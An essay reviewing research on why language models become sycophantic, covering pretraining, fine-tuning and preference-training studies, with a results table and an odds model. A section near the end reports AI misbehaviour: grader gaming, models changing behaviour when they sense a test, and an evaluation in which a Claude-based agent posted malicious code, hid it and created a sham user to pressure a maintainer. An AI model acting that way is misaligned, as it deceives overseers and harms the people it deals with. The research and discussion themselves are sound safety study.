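Language models first learn by predicting text, much of it written by people who flatter, defer and conform. A model could pick up these patterns before anyone had rewarded it for pleasing a user. If models then conform more in front of powerful colleagues, as people do, they may have learned this from human writing rather than from reward. In that case, their behaviour would not be independent evidence that reward produces conformity.

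Yao and colleagues found signs of this in models that had received no post-training. They put a claim about the answer before each multiple-choice question and varied who made it. A professor's claim influenced every one of these models more than a claim from an unreliable source did, and the sources had the same order of influence in later versions. Copying is a natural explanation, though it is also sensible to trust a professor more. Copying would explain less about why models give up an answer when a user objects, because the versions without post-training largely didn't do that.

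Developers then train models on example answers, which could also pass on flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models at successive stages of training, using three tests scored as percentages. The first measured how often a model dropped a correct answer under pressure. The second measured how often it sided with an opinion the user had stated, where 50% is neutral. The third measured how far its advice protected the user's self-image, for example by accepting a doubtful premise.

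| Test | Model | Before post-training | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
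| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the average change was only about a quarter of a point. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which counts against the idea that models flatter mainly because raters rewarded them for it.

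Human approval may still have had an influence at an earlier stage. Yang and colleagues note that more advanced models, which had already had preference training, wrote a sizeable share of the example answers. A small model could therefore have copied its flattery from a model whose developers had rewarded it for pleasing people.

### What preference training adds

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly and challenged its answers with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

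Yang and colleagues had measured a rise of only 3.3 points in the same model, from 60.5% to 63.8%. But their simulated users gave reasons and cited sources, and the model often gave in even before preference training. Preference training may matter more when the user insists without giving reasons.

Yao and colleagues identify another reason why such studies disagree. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim moves it by more than that answer's original lead. Suppose a claim moves two models by 2 units, and their original answers had leads of 1 and 3 units. Only the first model changes its answer, although the claim influenced both equally. Since post-training tends to increase these leads, it can make models look less sycophantic without reducing the user's influence.

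The cause that Blank and colleagues found has no close equivalent in the human research. Preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to give the rejected one. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, had written the rejected one. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, but their answers in the training data looked neutral. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples contained a factual correction by the user, and none showed a model giving up a right answer to please someone.

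When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They also trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the results. Training on only the preferred answers produced less than half the increase that training on the pairs did.

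*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports finding little sycophancy in the OLMo 3 data, even with refined probes and language models as judges. Yang and colleagues did detect slightly more activity along a sycophancy direction for preferred answers than for rejected ones in all three of their models. The signal may be too faint to see in any single answer and still have an effect across thousands of them.

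This is a serious difference from the employee who learned to praise managers because praise had been rewarded. OLMo 3 became more likely to give in to users without training examples in which giving in was rewarded. No human had to approve of the answers either, because the researchers preferred the large model's answers by default. We would explain a person's habit of flattery by past occasions when flattery worked, but there may be no such occasions in a model's training.

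In Tülu 3, by contrast, Blank and colleagues found that the same training stage slightly reduced sycophancy. When they replaced its data with pairs from the large and tiny models, sycophancy more than doubled. The effect of preference training evidently depends on what developers compare, so "reward for approval" describes it too loosely.

Where raters do favour agreement, the size of the effect depends on what the model already does. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by a constant $k$ for each prompt:

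$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = k\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the chances of agreement before and after training, and $k$ is above 1 if the reward favours agreement overall. If $k$ is 3, a model that agreed 50% of the time will agree 75% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only about 3% of the time. Reward can therefore make agreement much more common where the model already tends to agree, but it has little effect where the model almost never agrees.

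Animal trainers face a similar limit, since they can't reward a rat for pressing a lever until it presses one. But the rat may first press it by accident, while a model's first flattering reply can draw on centuries of human flattery.

### Needs, attention and privacy

The rats in devaluation experiments learned that the pellets were bad by getting ill. People's loneliness or worry about money can also change, but a prompt can only describe such a change to a model. A model that stops flattering after reading that approval no longer matters may be treating that statement as an instruction, or continuing a story about somebody who doesn't care. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence of a goal in a model than in a rat.

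Limited attention in people has no exact equivalent in language models either. Adding an arithmetic problem to a prompt doesn't occupy a model the way a second task occupies a person's working memory. Preventing a model from reasoning in writing before it answers may be a closer equivalent, but that also makes its answers worse.

The gestures and expressions that people fail to notice in themselves have no real counterpart in text. Du and colleagues mention exclamation marks and emoticons as substitutes, but a model produces these the same way it produces words. It has no separate channel that might give it away, as foot-shaking does for a human participant.

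Privacy is perhaps the hardest condition to reproduce for a model. People have privacy at home, but a model's "secret" ballot, as in the fruit vote, still goes to the researchers. Researchers can examine the model's internals instead, but the probes that separated three modes of sycophancy may have detected differences between the prompts rather than between the modes.

A promise of secrecy may even suggest to a model that it is being tested. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, warned that AI systems can become aware of being tested and said that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. A model might then behave differently in "private" because it has recognised a test of whether privacy matters.

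### Learning to game the grader

Du and colleagues' account could suggest that sycophancy in models is at worst a bad habit left over from training. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano raised the concern that training can produce something closer to a tactic. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the argument that training gives models an incentive to score highly rather than to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano thought the stakes went far beyond flattery. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes a warning from the opening lecture of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

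Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. While trying to complete a task, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When a human who maintained the project stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and tried to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable.

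This behaviour looks much more like tactical approval-seeking than complimenting a poem does. The agent needed one particular person's agreement and invented an ally to get it. It also took the initiative, which Du and colleagues consider rare in AI sycophancy. The idea of a fake supporter could come from a trained reflex, since people have used that trick online for years, but fitting it to this maintainer and request probably required some planning.

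The example still doesn't show that everyday flattery works this way. A person who once planned an elaborate fraud may also praise friends' cooking without thinking. A model could also game a grader out of habit, since phrases that earned high scores in training may keep earning them even if the model doesn't predict what the grader will reward.

A better grader should gradually train out such a habit but, like a penalty for agreement, it may teach a tactical model to look for subtler mistakes. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for known exploits to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

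Despite these differences, the human and animal evidence supports one conclusion that applies to models: a history of reward doesn't show which process is running now. The rats that stopped pressing and the rats that carried on are enough to refute the general claim that it does, whether or not models resemble rats or people. Neural networks could be a special case, but OLMo 3's training data didn't even make it obvious that the model would become more sycophantic, let alone how. Likewise, a record of every thumbs-up used to train GPT-4o wouldn't show whether the model had become warmer towards everyone or better at guessing what each user wanted to hear.
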